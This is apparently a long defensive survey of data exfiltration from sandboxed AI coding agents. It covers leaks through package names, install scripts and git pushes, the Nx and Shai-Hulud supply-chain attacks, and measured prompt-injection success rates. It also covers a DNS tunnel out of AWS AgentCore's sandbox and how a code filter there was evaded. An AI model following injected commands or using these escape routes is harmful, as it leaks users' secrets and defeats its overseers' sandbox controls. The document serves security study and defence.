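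A hijacked agent could also request a package that doesn't exist and put data in its name. npm allows names of up to 214 characters, enough for most API keys. Normally only the registry's operator would see the request. But an attacker who had published two otherwise unused packages might receive one bit by checking npm's public download counts to see which one the agent installed. Automated scanners also download new packages, so the counts would be hard to interpret.

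Installation scripts are a bigger danger. They have the same access as the agent's other commands, so they can read private files and send them anywhere the network allows, including GitHub.

Package tools read the registry's address from configuration files, environment variables or the command line, and a repository can contain its own npm configuration file. If an attacker changes the address to their own server, the tool sends its requests there and installs whatever comes back. The new hostname can also carry data out if the sandbox does its own DNS lookups.

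An agent can also publish a package that contains private files. Publishing requires an account token, but hidden instructions can give the agent the attacker's token, as they did in the theft from Claude Cowork. The attacker then downloads the package.

The table compares four defences. A read-only mirror is an internal server that provides copies of packages and accepts no uploads from the agent. Pinned versions come from a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package and usually a checksum, a code that changes if anyone alters the package.

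| Route | Allowlist that includes public registries | Read-only mirror as the only reachable server | Install scripts disabled | Pinned versions with checksums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data in a package name | Lets it through to the registry | Stops it, unless the mirror asks the public registry for packages it lacks | No effect | No effect |
| Install script that sends files | Stops uploads to unlisted domains only | Stops the upload | Stops the script | Stops a new malicious version, but not one already pinned |
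| Changed registry address | Stops it, unless the new server is under an allowed domain | Stops it | No effect | Rejects altered packages, but only after the request has gone out |
| Publishing private files | Lets it through if uploads use an allowed host | Stops it | No effect | No effect |

The package mirror gives the broadest protection, but only if the sandbox can't reach anything else. Mirrors also need protection. OpenAI (2026) reported that a shared package repository had become a way out of its test environment.

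Some newer controls on publishing protect other people more than the owner of the files. Anthropic says its proxy for cloud sessions never adds a user's stored secrets to requests to npm, PyPI and several other public registries. A hijacked agent therefore can't use those secrets to publish from the user's account, but it could still publish with an attacker's token. GitHub, which runs npm, plans to require a person to approve each release made with certain automation tokens, starting around January 2027. That should slow the spread of malicious packages, but it would do little against a leak to the attacker's own account, because the attacker would be the person approving the release.

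### Turning off install scripts

For years npm ran the install scripts of every package it downloaded unless the user turned them off. Version 12 reversed that default in July 2026, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). A dependency's script now runs only if the project has approved it.

Before then, disabling install scripts did not always stop a package from running code during installation. A project can take a dependency from a git repository instead of the registry. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that such a repository could include a settings file that made npm run a different program in place of git, even with install scripts disabled. Version 12 refuses dependencies from git repositories and other web addresses unless the user allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming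 breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) adds that version 12 also blocks a build step that npm used to run automatically whenever a package contained a file called binding.gyp.

The new default does not fully protect agents. Robert points out in a blog post on the change that npm still runs the project's own scripts. A hostile repository can therefore run code without a malicious dependency. The list of approved scripts is in package.json, so the repository's author writes it, and an agent that can edit the file may be able to add to it.

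Python's pip offers a similar choice. It runs no package code when it installs a wheel, a ready-built package, but it may run a setup script when it has to build a package from source. Users can tell pip to accept only wheels.

Disabling install scripts may only delay an attack. Agents often run a project's tests straight after installing its dependencies, and a package's ordinary code runs as soon as the tests import it. In the malicious Python packages that Ryan and colleagues examined, 266 pieces of code were labelled as ways of running during installation or building, and only 25 as ways of running on import. Attackers evidently preferred installation, but they could switch to import if install scripts were disabled.

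Another defence is to wait before installing a new version. Malicious versions often disappear quickly, but a delay helps only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. pnpm, a rival to npm, has refused packages less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026, according to Robert. npm offers a delay but leaves it off by default. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days before suggesting a new version but still proposes security fixes immediately.

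### Pushing data to a git host

A git remote is a copy of a repository on another server that git can send commits to. A fresh clone has one remote, the repository it came from. An agent can add another with a single command, which changes only a settings file in the project. If the new remote is a stranger's repository on GitHub, a push can send the project's history as well as its current files. The history may include a password that somebody committed and later deleted.

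The server accepts a push only from an account with write access, so the agent can use either a token from the attacker or the user's login. On a laptop, git and GitHub's command-line tool, gh, usually keep the user logged in, and any program the agent starts may be able to use that login. With it, the agent can create a public repository in the user's account, which the attacker can then read.

If the project is already public, the agent can leak data without adding a new remote. A branch name is long enough for an API key, and a commit message can hold far more. A reviewer who concentrates on the changed files could miss either one, and the data is public as soon as the push arrives. Deleting it afterwards may not help. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) reports that the company, which scans GitHub for exposed secrets, keeps copies of public material and could still analyse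 repositories that GitHub had removed.

In a private repository, a secret in a branch name is visible only to people who can already read the project, but that may still be more people than should see it.

### Git proxies and narrower credentials

A proxy that decrypts HTTPS requests can allow git clones from many repositories but pushes to only one, because the URL path differs for clones and pushes and includes the repository's owner and name. A rule based on HTTP methods can't separate clones from pushes, since both use POST. Git can also connect through SSH, another encrypted protocol, so the sandbox must block SSH or route it through a control that can parse git traffic.

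NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* starts with Claude Code running behind a proxy that allows reads from GitHub's API but blocks API writes and pushes over HTTPS. The proxy logs the method, path and reason for each refusal, so the user can see what the agent tried to do before granting it more access.

Anthropic's git proxy for cloud sessions also keeps the user's GitHub credentials out of the virtual machine. The git client inside has a temporary session credential, which the proxy exchanges for the real one. Requests to GitHub's API work only for repositories the user has attached to the session. Requests for any other repository's source archive also fail, even if it is public.

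The proxy's limits on branches have loosened. Anthropic first said the proxy checked that Claude was pushing only to the configured branch, and in July 2026 Anthropic still limited pushes to the session's current branch. By November the proxy rejected branch deletions and pushes of tags, which are labels for particular commits, but it let a session update any branch that GitHub's own rules allowed. Anthropic says those rules don't block a push if the connected account is allowed to bypass them.

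Which repository an agent pushes to usually matters more for privacy than which branch, because anyone who can read a repository can read all its branches. But a push can also change the scripts that GitHub runs automatically for a project, and those scripts may have access to secrets the agent lacks. Microsoft says Copilot guards against this by requiring someone with write access to approve the automated workflows its pull requests trigger.

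Without a git proxy, limiting a token to one repository still reduces the damage, because someone who steals it can't use it to open the company's other projects. The limit doesn't stop an agent from pushing with a token the attacker supplied, so the network control is still necessary.

A convenient setup step can override a narrow limit on repository access. Anthropic's *Web quickstart* describes a command that copies the user's gh token to Anthropic for use in cloud sessions. The user's sessions can then access any repository that the token can. Someone who uses gh for both personal and company projects may be giving a session more access than its task requires.

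### The Nx attack of August 2025

Nx is a build tool with about six million installs a week. The attack on it began with an automatic check of pull request titles, according to the Nx team's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025). An attacker submitted a title containing shell commands, and the check ran them with permission to change the repository. The attacker then put an altered script on a new branch and started the project's publishing workflow there. The workflow gave the script access to Nx's npm token.

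The attackers used that token to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages on August 26. The packages' install script collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm. It also searched for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and ran any it found with permission requests turned off and a prompt to list files that might be sensitive. The script then used the victim's gh login to create a public GitHub repository and upload the results.

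A domain allowlist that included npm and GitHub would have permitted all of this. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that the stolen data went to the victims' own accounts. The attackers therefore depended on the victims' logins. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* explains that the malware uploaded nothing unless gh, GitHub's command-line tool, was present and could create a repository, so some people may have had their secrets collected on disk but never sent.

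Wiz and GitGuardian, both security companies, analysed the leaked data separately:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing at least one secret |
| Different secrets in the first leak | Over 2,000, all verified | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
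| Secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid ones | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |
| Victims with an AI assistant installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Success of the AI search | Data sent in under a quarter of cases | File list written on 95 of 366 machines |

The companies collected different samples and counted different things, which probably explains much of the gap. They agree that the AI search usually failed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attackers used three versions of their instructions. Describing the search as penetration testing, an authorised test of a system's defences, led to refusals. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because it could only work in certain folders by default. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files.

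The assistants contributed little even when they complied. Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in the 20,000 files obtained through the AI search. Ordinary code in the install script had already taken the more useful GitHub tokens.

When GitHub removed the first repositories, it hid the stolen tokens from new readers but did not disable them, and nearly 90% still worked more than 24 hours later. The second leak began on August 28, when the attackers started using those tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitHub had revoked most of the tokens by the evening of August 30, leaving about 5% valid.

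The malicious packages were on npm for four hours, so a 24-hour delay on installing new releases would have blocked them. A lockfile would also have protected projects already pinned to an earlier version, at least during ordinary installs. Nx replaced its long-lived npm token with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from an approved automated workflow. It also began requiring a person to approve each release.

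### The Shai-Hulud worms

In September 2025, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm. It stole credentials from developers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which could spread the worm to anyone who installed them. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) puts the September outbreak at about 180 packages. A second wave on November 24 affected over 26,000 public repositories. An AI agent that installed an infected package could have set off the worm just as a person could, though neither wave needed one.

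Some of the 2026 attacks also worked without one. On May 11 a new wave reached TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript packages, and then packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others. According to Akamai, the attackers hijacked a legitimate release workflow by tampering with its cache, the files it keeps between runs. They then published through npm's trusted publishing system. Nx's change therefore didn't protect projects whose release workflow was compromised. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the day after the attack, which made it easier for others to copy. In June GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from altering the shared cache.

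On June 3 a wave called Miasma infected 57 packages. It used binding.gyp to run code during installation, according to Hive Security (2026). A user who looked only for declared install scripts could have missed it. npm 12, released the following month, blocks this method by default.

Other attacks in 2026 used coding agents. SANDWORM_MODE, which the security company Socket disclosed in February, spread through at least 19 npm packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that it added hostile MCP servers to the settings of AI assistants and stole API keys for nine language model providers. Kodem Security's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) describes a module that planted hidden instructions for coding assistants. The module shows what the attackers wanted the assistants to do, but it is weaker evidence that many complied, especially given the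 poor results in the Nx attack.

A wave of malware on May 19 compromised 323 packages, starting with AntV, a family of charting tools. The malware added itself to VS Code's automatic tasks and to Claude Code's hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, in this case the start of a session. The language model doesn't choose the hook commands, so the attack relied less on persuading a model, and training the model to resist hidden instructions offers no protection against them.

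*Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) describes another campaign that came less than a month after npm 12 disabled install scripts by default. The campaign's code could run when a developer opened an infected repository or started an AI coding session, even if no package was being installed at that point.

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before starting an interactive session there for the first time. This gives some protection against an unfamiliar repository, but probably less when malware adds a hook to a project the user already trusts. Claude Code's cloud sessions also load a repository's hooks, according to Anthropic's documentation in July 2026. A malicious hook there would still be subject to the session's network limits and git proxy, while on a laptop without a sandbox it would have the developer's own access.

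Uninstalling the infected package does not remove the hook. Hive Security recommends checking the folders that hold agent and editor settings, along with the project's automated workflows, before opening an unfamiliar project.

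## How often agents run injected commands

Rehberger had to reword his instructions before Claude Code would leak an API key through ping, and he needed several attempts to get Amazon Q to install a program. One success is enough for this kind of disclosure, because it proves that a leak is possible. To measure how often attempts succeed, researchers have to repeat attacks many times and count the failures too.

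### The AIShellJack tests of 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) measured how often Cursor and GitHub Copilot ran injected commands. Its testing program, AIShellJack, used 314 attack payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The researchers hid each payload in a rules file, which developers often download from strangers. Most payloads described an action in neutral technical language and left the agent to work out the command. AIShellJack opened a project, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and logged the commands the agent ran over the next three minutes. The five scenarios each used a different open-source project: a TypeScript application, a PyTorch program, a C++ tool, a browser extension and a Python web framework. Each test ran once, with automatic approval of commands turned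 on.

In Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the language model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the payloads succeeded, depending on the scenario. The rates also varied by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Payloads | Successes across five scenarios | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection (gathering data to steal) | 20 | 77 of 100 | 77.0% |
| Credential access (finding passwords and keys) | 39 | 133 of 195 | 68.2% |
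| Persistence (keeping access for later) | 37 | 116 of 185 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 25 of 45 | 55.6% |

AIShellJack could count an attack as successful even if the agent completed only part of it. It compared the words in the expected and logged commands, treating equivalent programs such as curl and wget as the same. It recorded a success if at least 20% of the expected words matched, or if any match went beyond routine setup such as changing folders.

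That rule is lenient, so two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the program's verdict in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had completed the intended action. If the same share applied to exfiltration, about half of those attempts would have run in full.

The exfiltration rate is also the least certain of the four because it depends on only nine payloads. Two of them worked in the PyTorch project and seven in the C++ project.

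Success rates varied with the program running the model. In the TypeScript project, attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. The attacker's wording mattered far more. In a smaller test of Cursor with 20 collection payloads, the number of successes stayed between 15 and 19 when the user's request changed, but ranged from 0 to 19 when the rules file presented the payload differently, so testing only one wording could wrongly suggest that Cursor was safe.

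Liu and colleagues also tested what would happen if the agent couldn't run harmful commands directly. They told it to write the commands into the project's main program instead, and 277 of 314 attempts produced a file containing parts of the attack. A developer who checks every terminal command could still set off the attack by starting that program.

### The 84% figure for exfiltration

In the AIShellJack study's tests of Cursor's Auto mode, data exfiltration succeeded 55.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the 11 attack types, and persistence succeeded 62.7% of the time. The study's tables contradict a later survey by Maloyan and Namiot, which reports AIShellJack's highest success rate as 84%, for exfiltration, and its lowest as 41%, for persistence.

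The survey's 84.1% matches the success rate for all 314 payloads in the scenario where Cursor's Auto mode did worst. Its 41.1% matches the rate for all the payloads when Copilot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the TypeScript project. Maloyan and Namiot seem to have mistaken the two ends of the study's overall range for the results of two types of attack.

### Tests on newer models

AIShellJack's figures are out of date because they cover Cursor 1.2.2 and models from the first half of 2025. Researchers have since tested newer models, but with different attacks and stricter definitions of success, so their rates are not directly comparable with AIShellJack's.

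*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents using 13 models. The tasks included coding, calling software tools and operating a computer through its screen. Attackers could read the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and met a requirement for concealing it. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Training and model family explained more of the difference than capability did.

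Gray Swan, which organised the competition, also maintains a benchmark built from attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document describing the company's tests before release, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
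| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

In the coding scenarios alone, the rate for Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was 0.3%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%.

The 0.3% covers both Fable 5.1 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety classifier passed the request to Opus 4.8 in roughly half the coding runs. Anthropic found similar attack success rates whichever model answered, and the tests left out its extra protections against prompt injection. However, the attacks were written for other models. Attackers tailor their text to the model they are targeting, so Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted. Someone working specifically against Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

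The choice of attacks also affects the result. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The larger test set probably explains most of the increase.

Anthropic also tests coding agents against a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks based on the model's responses. In February 2026, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, according to VentureBeat. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, gives attack success rates of 2.09% against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so its higher rate may mean the attacks had improved.

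Agents have done worse against harmful skills. A skill is a set of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) combined 48 injections with ordinary tasks to make 139 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, attempted the injected action in 36.0% of them. Adding a general security policy to its standing instructions reduced this to 26.6%, and a more specific policy to 23.0%. The agent completed slightly more of the users' tasks with the policies than without them.

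An injected command should be harder for an agent to spot in a skill than in a bug report, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. *SkillJect* (2026) tested skills with the harmful part hidden in a supporting file. The attacks sometimes worked even on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was more resistant than the other models in the paper's main comparison.

In August 2026, Rehberger's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (published as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported attack success rates of 60–80% in a small targeted test. An evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found a rate of 0.00% across 72 scenarios with ten runs each. Both results can be correct. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would make a true rate above about 0.4% unlikely for attacks like those tested, but would not show how the agent handles an attack the testers hadn't thought of.

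*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so even the September results do not cover its latest one.

### How a low rate adds up

A success rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the result of one attempt does not affect the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

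P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the single-attempt rates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, this gives:

| Attempts | p = 0.1% (Fable 5.1) | p = 0.4% (Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 98.2% |

The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, but in practice they aren't. For Opus 5, the formula predicts a 5.8% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 4.8%. For Fable 5, it predicts 8.6%, but the measured rate was 6.5%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so a failure makes another failure in the same scenario more likely.

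The difference can be much larger over a long series. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the first injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight.

The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers who can see why an attempt failed may make the next one more likely to succeed. But each extra attempt also increases the chance that somebody notices.

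The same text can also reach many agents. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, one will obey on average, whether or not the agents act independently. But if they all use the same model and tend to react in the same way, most attacks may get no agents to obey, while an occasional attack gets many.

### From an executed command to a leak

Most of these tests count what the agent did, while a company with secrets to protect wants to know whether data reached an outsider. That probability has three parts:

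P(leak) = P(agent reads the text) × P(command runs, once read) × P(data gets out, once the command runs)

The tests mainly measure the second part. They put the hostile text where the agent is likely to read it, so they show little about how often developers encounter such text. Few of them filter the network, so they also show little about the third part.

AIShellJack recorded the commands the agent ran and the code it changed, but not what reached an outside server. Its 55.6% exfiltration rate is therefore the share of tests in which the agent ran a matching command. Some of those commands could have failed because a file was missing or the three minutes ran out. The same agent could also run all of them without leaking data if its sandbox had no outbound channel.

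Later tests define success more strictly, but still not all of them send data out. In an example from *MetaPI* (2026), hidden instructions in a project's documentation told an agent to copy a system file to another folder on the same machine. A language model judged the attack successful only if the agent made the copy, not if it merely wrote the command in a comment. The agent made the copy and also completed the user's task, so the user had no failed task to investigate. The attack got past two defences that relied on prompting, but five others stopped it.

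*CARI* (2026) also counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action. It ran 15 trials for each combination of attack and model. Its agents communicate with imitation services on the local machine, so the trials are safe and repeatable but can't show whether a real network control would have stopped the traffic.

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) comes closer to measuring a real theft. It reports 1,200 runs, each in a new container, with 50 runs for every combination of task, model and form of attack. In one of its two tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the agent opened a connection that gave the attacker a command line and the attacker's side read the secrets. Reviewers checked every run by hand and noted whether the agent's final answer warned the user about the suspicious text.

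The third part of the calculation matters most when the first two are hard to control. If a company's network blocks all unauthorised traffic, a model that runs half the injected commands leaks no more over the network than one that runs one in a thousand. Testing resolvers directly can show whether DNS lookups still get out, without needing a language model to run an injected command.

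## DNS in Amazon's code interpreter, 2025–2026

In 2025, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust tested whether DNS lookups could carry data out of Amazon's code interpreter. The interpreter is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of AWS services for building and running AI agents, and can run Python, JavaScript and shell commands. Each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that keeps its files and processes separate from those of other sessions.

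Whoever sets up the interpreter chooses one of three network modes:

- Public mode gives the code full internet access.
- Sandbox mode blocks ordinary internet connections but lets the code use Amazon's S3 storage.
- VPC mode connects the code to the customer's virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS whose rules the customer sets.

AWS originally described sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access", according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026). Amazon's launch post, as copied in HKU SPACE's *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* (2025), promised that code stays isolated from other workloads and from the rest of AWS. BeyondTrust praised how well the microVMs provide this separation, but it does not by itself stop a program from sending its own data to the internet.

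VPC mode did not exist when BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. Customers who wanted to keep the interpreter off the internet had only sandbox mode until September 25, when AWS announced VPC mode in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025).

### Why sandbox mode answered DNS queries

Programs reach S3 by name, so sandboxed code had to be able to look up S3's address. The resolver that handled these lookups also resolved every other name on the public internet. Sandbox mode blocked connections to those other hosts but not the lookups.

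BeyondTrust set up an interpreter in sandbox mode and had it request a web page from a domain its researchers were monitoring. The request failed, but the researchers received the DNS lookup for it. PortSwigger had described the same pattern in web servers behind a firewall.

*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the same result from another starting point. Inside the microVM, Unit 42 found a web address that Amazon's software used to upload logs to S3. To use that address, the machine had to be able to look up names. Unit 42 first looked up an AWS name, which worked as expected, and then google.com, which also worked. It then looked up a test word as a subdomain of a domain it controlled, and its name server logged the word at once. The query came from an Amazon address, as it would if Amazon's resolver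 had forwarded it.

### From one lookup to a remote session

AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's first result within three days but asked for a fuller demonstration that sent commands into the sandbox and returned their output. This was harder because the sandbox could look up only address records, not TXT records, which hold more data.

BeyondTrust got around this the way Pearson did in 1998, by sending data in as IP addresses and reading the output from the names the sandbox looked up. The researchers could then type commands into the sandbox as if logged in to it. Refusing TXT queries therefore slows such a channel but does not close it.

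An attacker first has to get the program running inside the interpreter. BeyondTrust did this by hiding instructions in a CSV file. If an agent reads the file as part of its prompt, it may copy the attacker's instructions into the Python it writes for the interpreter. BeyondTrust gives no success rate for this step, so its demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not that it is easy. An attacker could also tamper with one of the more than 270 third-party packages that come with the interpreter. In September 2026, Mascellino reported in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that flaws in AgentCore's developer kit could also let attackers run commands in the sandbox.

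### How cloud permissions set the size of a leak

An attacker's reach depended mostly on the interpreter's role, the set of AWS permissions that its code can use. Without a role, an interpreter holds only what the agent has given it, such as an uploaded file, but a role may also let it read the company's stored data. BeyondTrust gave its test interpreter access to S3, listed the files there, and then extracted invented customer records, API keys and revenue figures through DNS.

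Developers can easily give the interpreter a role with more permissions than it needs. AWS lets the same role serve the interpreter, the Runtime (which runs the agent itself) and the Gateway (which connects agents to other tools). A Gateway may need to read passwords from Secrets Manager, Amazon's password store. If a developer reuses the Gateway's role for the interpreter, the interpreter also gets that permission, which a tool for running calculations doesn't need.

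In March 2026, BeyondTrust also criticised the default role in AWS's starter toolkit, which sets up agents for developers. It wrote that the role could read every S3 bucket (storage folder) in the account and had full access to the company's DynamoDB databases and all its stored secrets. Some published example projects used the same role. By June 2026, the role described in AWS's *Runtime Permissions* was narrower. It covered container images, logs and calls to language models, but not S3, DynamoDB or stored secrets. AWS may have reduced the role's permissions, or the two sources may describe different roles. A company that used the toolkit would need to check its own role to know what access it grants.

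Unit 42 also found that the toolkit's automatically created roles let an agent run code in every code interpreter in the account. Each interpreter acts with its own role, so an attacker who had taken over an agent with few permissions could run code with the permissions of a more privileged interpreter. AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

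Sandbox mode did restrict what code could do with a role inside the sandbox. AWS says that only S3 was reachable, although BeyondTrust also mentions DynamoDB. Permission to read Secrets Manager would therefore have been of little use there. But a role works through temporary credentials, which also work outside the sandbox. In Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, a researcher had sandboxed code fetch its own credentials and return them as ordinary output, then used them outside to reach AWS services that the sandbox blocked.

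That researcher was already allowed to run code in the interpreter and read its output. With DNS open, a program planted by a stranger could have sent out the same credentials. Encoded in base32, 1,000 bytes of credentials would fit in seven full-length queries. The stranger could then use them to download a whole database directly from AWS, if the role permitted it, so the damage would depend on the role's permissions across AWS and hardly at all on how much data DNS could carry.

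Unit 42 believes the word "sandbox" made matters worse because it led users to attach powerful roles that they would never have given an interpreter in public mode. Unit 42 gives no figures, but a customer could reasonably have done this after reading AWS's original description.

### The metadata service

The credentials come from the metadata service, an internal address in each microVM where programs can fetch their settings and permissions. Besides the DNS channel, Unit 42 reported a weakness in this service, which answered simple requests without requiring a session token, a temporary code that a program must request first. This weakness is separate from the DNS channel and has a different fix.

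This makes little difference in the code interpreter, as Unit 42 points out. The interpreter is designed to run arbitrary code, which can also request a token.

The danger was greater in the Runtime, which is not meant to run untrusted code. An agent there may have an ordinary web flaw that lets an attacker choose an address for it to fetch. If the attacker chose the metadata service's address, the agent could return its own credentials, with no need for DNS. Requiring a token stops most such attacks, because the attacker usually controls only the address and can't make the agent request a token first.

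From February 14, 2026, AWS made newly deployed agents require the token. By default, code interpreters in accounts that had already used AgentCore could still accept requests without one. The change did not affect DNS, which stayed open for another two months.

AWS had tried to block requests to the metadata service by searching the submitted code for certain text, but Sonrai found that splitting up the text got past the filter. AWS did not consider access to the credentials a flaw in the code interpreter. It replied that reaching the service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting their roles' permissions.

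### A fix, a rollback and another fix

AWS changed its mind about the DNS channel more than once:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that DNS queries leave the sandbox |
| October 20 | BeyondTrust submits the two-way channel, which AWS reproduces two days later |
| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has rolled the fix back; Unit 42 reports the same channel |
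| December 23 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation instead |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings and its code |
| April 7 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| April 15 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS said it had withdrawn the first fix "due to other factors", which it has not explained, and was working on a sturdier one. Blocking the lookups may have broken something customers relied on. A week after deciding against a fix, AWS rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

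AWS said publicly that the service was working as expected, that sandbox mode needed DNS for S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation could use VPC mode. It changed its description of sandbox mode to "limited external network access" and mentioned DNS resolution. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026), an independent test of the network modes, reports that the flaw received no CVE identifier because AWS treated it as documented behaviour.

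BeyondTrust replied that AWS had created a clear expectation of isolation. Prompt injection may get hostile code into an interpreter, and a customer who had read the original description would have relied on the sandbox to stop that code from sending anything out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo warned organisations that sandbox mode does not completely isolate code from outside networks.

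AWS was right that the sandbox needed DNS, and a more accurate description helps customers choosing a mode for the first time. It helps much less if a customer chose sandbox mode in August 2025 and has no reason to reread the page. The need to reach S3 also justifies only lookups of S3's names. The April fix supports this, since S3 kept working after AWS stopped the resolver from answering queries for the rest of the internet.

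When Gebala tested sandbox mode on April 26, 2026, lookups of google.com and github.com failed. Four AWS names still resolved, but only S3 accepted a connection. The lookups that still work are far less useful to an attacker because Amazon runs the name servers that receive them.

Gebala found the channel closed and wondered whether Unit 42 had tested public mode by mistake. A simpler explanation is that AWS closed the channel between the two tests. According to BeyondTrust's timeline, it did so eight days after Unit 42 published and 11 days before Gebala's test. By May, AWS's *Resource management* page no longer mentioned DNS resolution in sandbox mode.

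### S3 as another way out

Code in sandbox mode can still send data out through S3. In Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, researcher Nigel Sood confirmed that AWS had closed the DNS channel, then built a similar remote session from S3 uploads and downloads. Sandboxed code could read and write another organisation's storage, so an attacker can leave commands in their own bucket and collect the results there.

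Gebala assumed that the interpreter could upload to an attacker's bucket only if its role allowed it. Sood found that the interpreter needed no role, because the attacker can supply a presigned URL, a web address with temporary permission built in. A narrow role still protects the company's stored data, but it doesn't stop the code from uploading a file that a user has just given the agent.

S3 also carries whole files, so it is a better route than DNS for stealing data. Sood does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS intends sandboxed code to use S3, can't know which buckets each customer needs, and might break existing projects by restricting them. The preset allowlists that include all of Amazon's storage have the same weakness.

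### Whether VPC mode closes the DNS channel

AWS recommended VPC mode to both research teams and said it provides complete network isolation. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, a tool in this mode can by default communicate only with resources inside the same VPC. This default restricts direct connections, but the tool can still communicate outside the VPC through DNS.

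AWS gives every VPC a DNS resolver that answers queries for public names, as its *Introducing Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall* (2021) explains. Security groups, network access control lists and AWS Network Firewall don't block queries to this resolver, according to AWS's *How to Get Started with Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall*. AWS introduced DNS Firewall, which controls which names the resolver may look up, partly because customers were worried about exfiltration over DNS. AWS therefore knew about this gap four years before it launched AgentCore.

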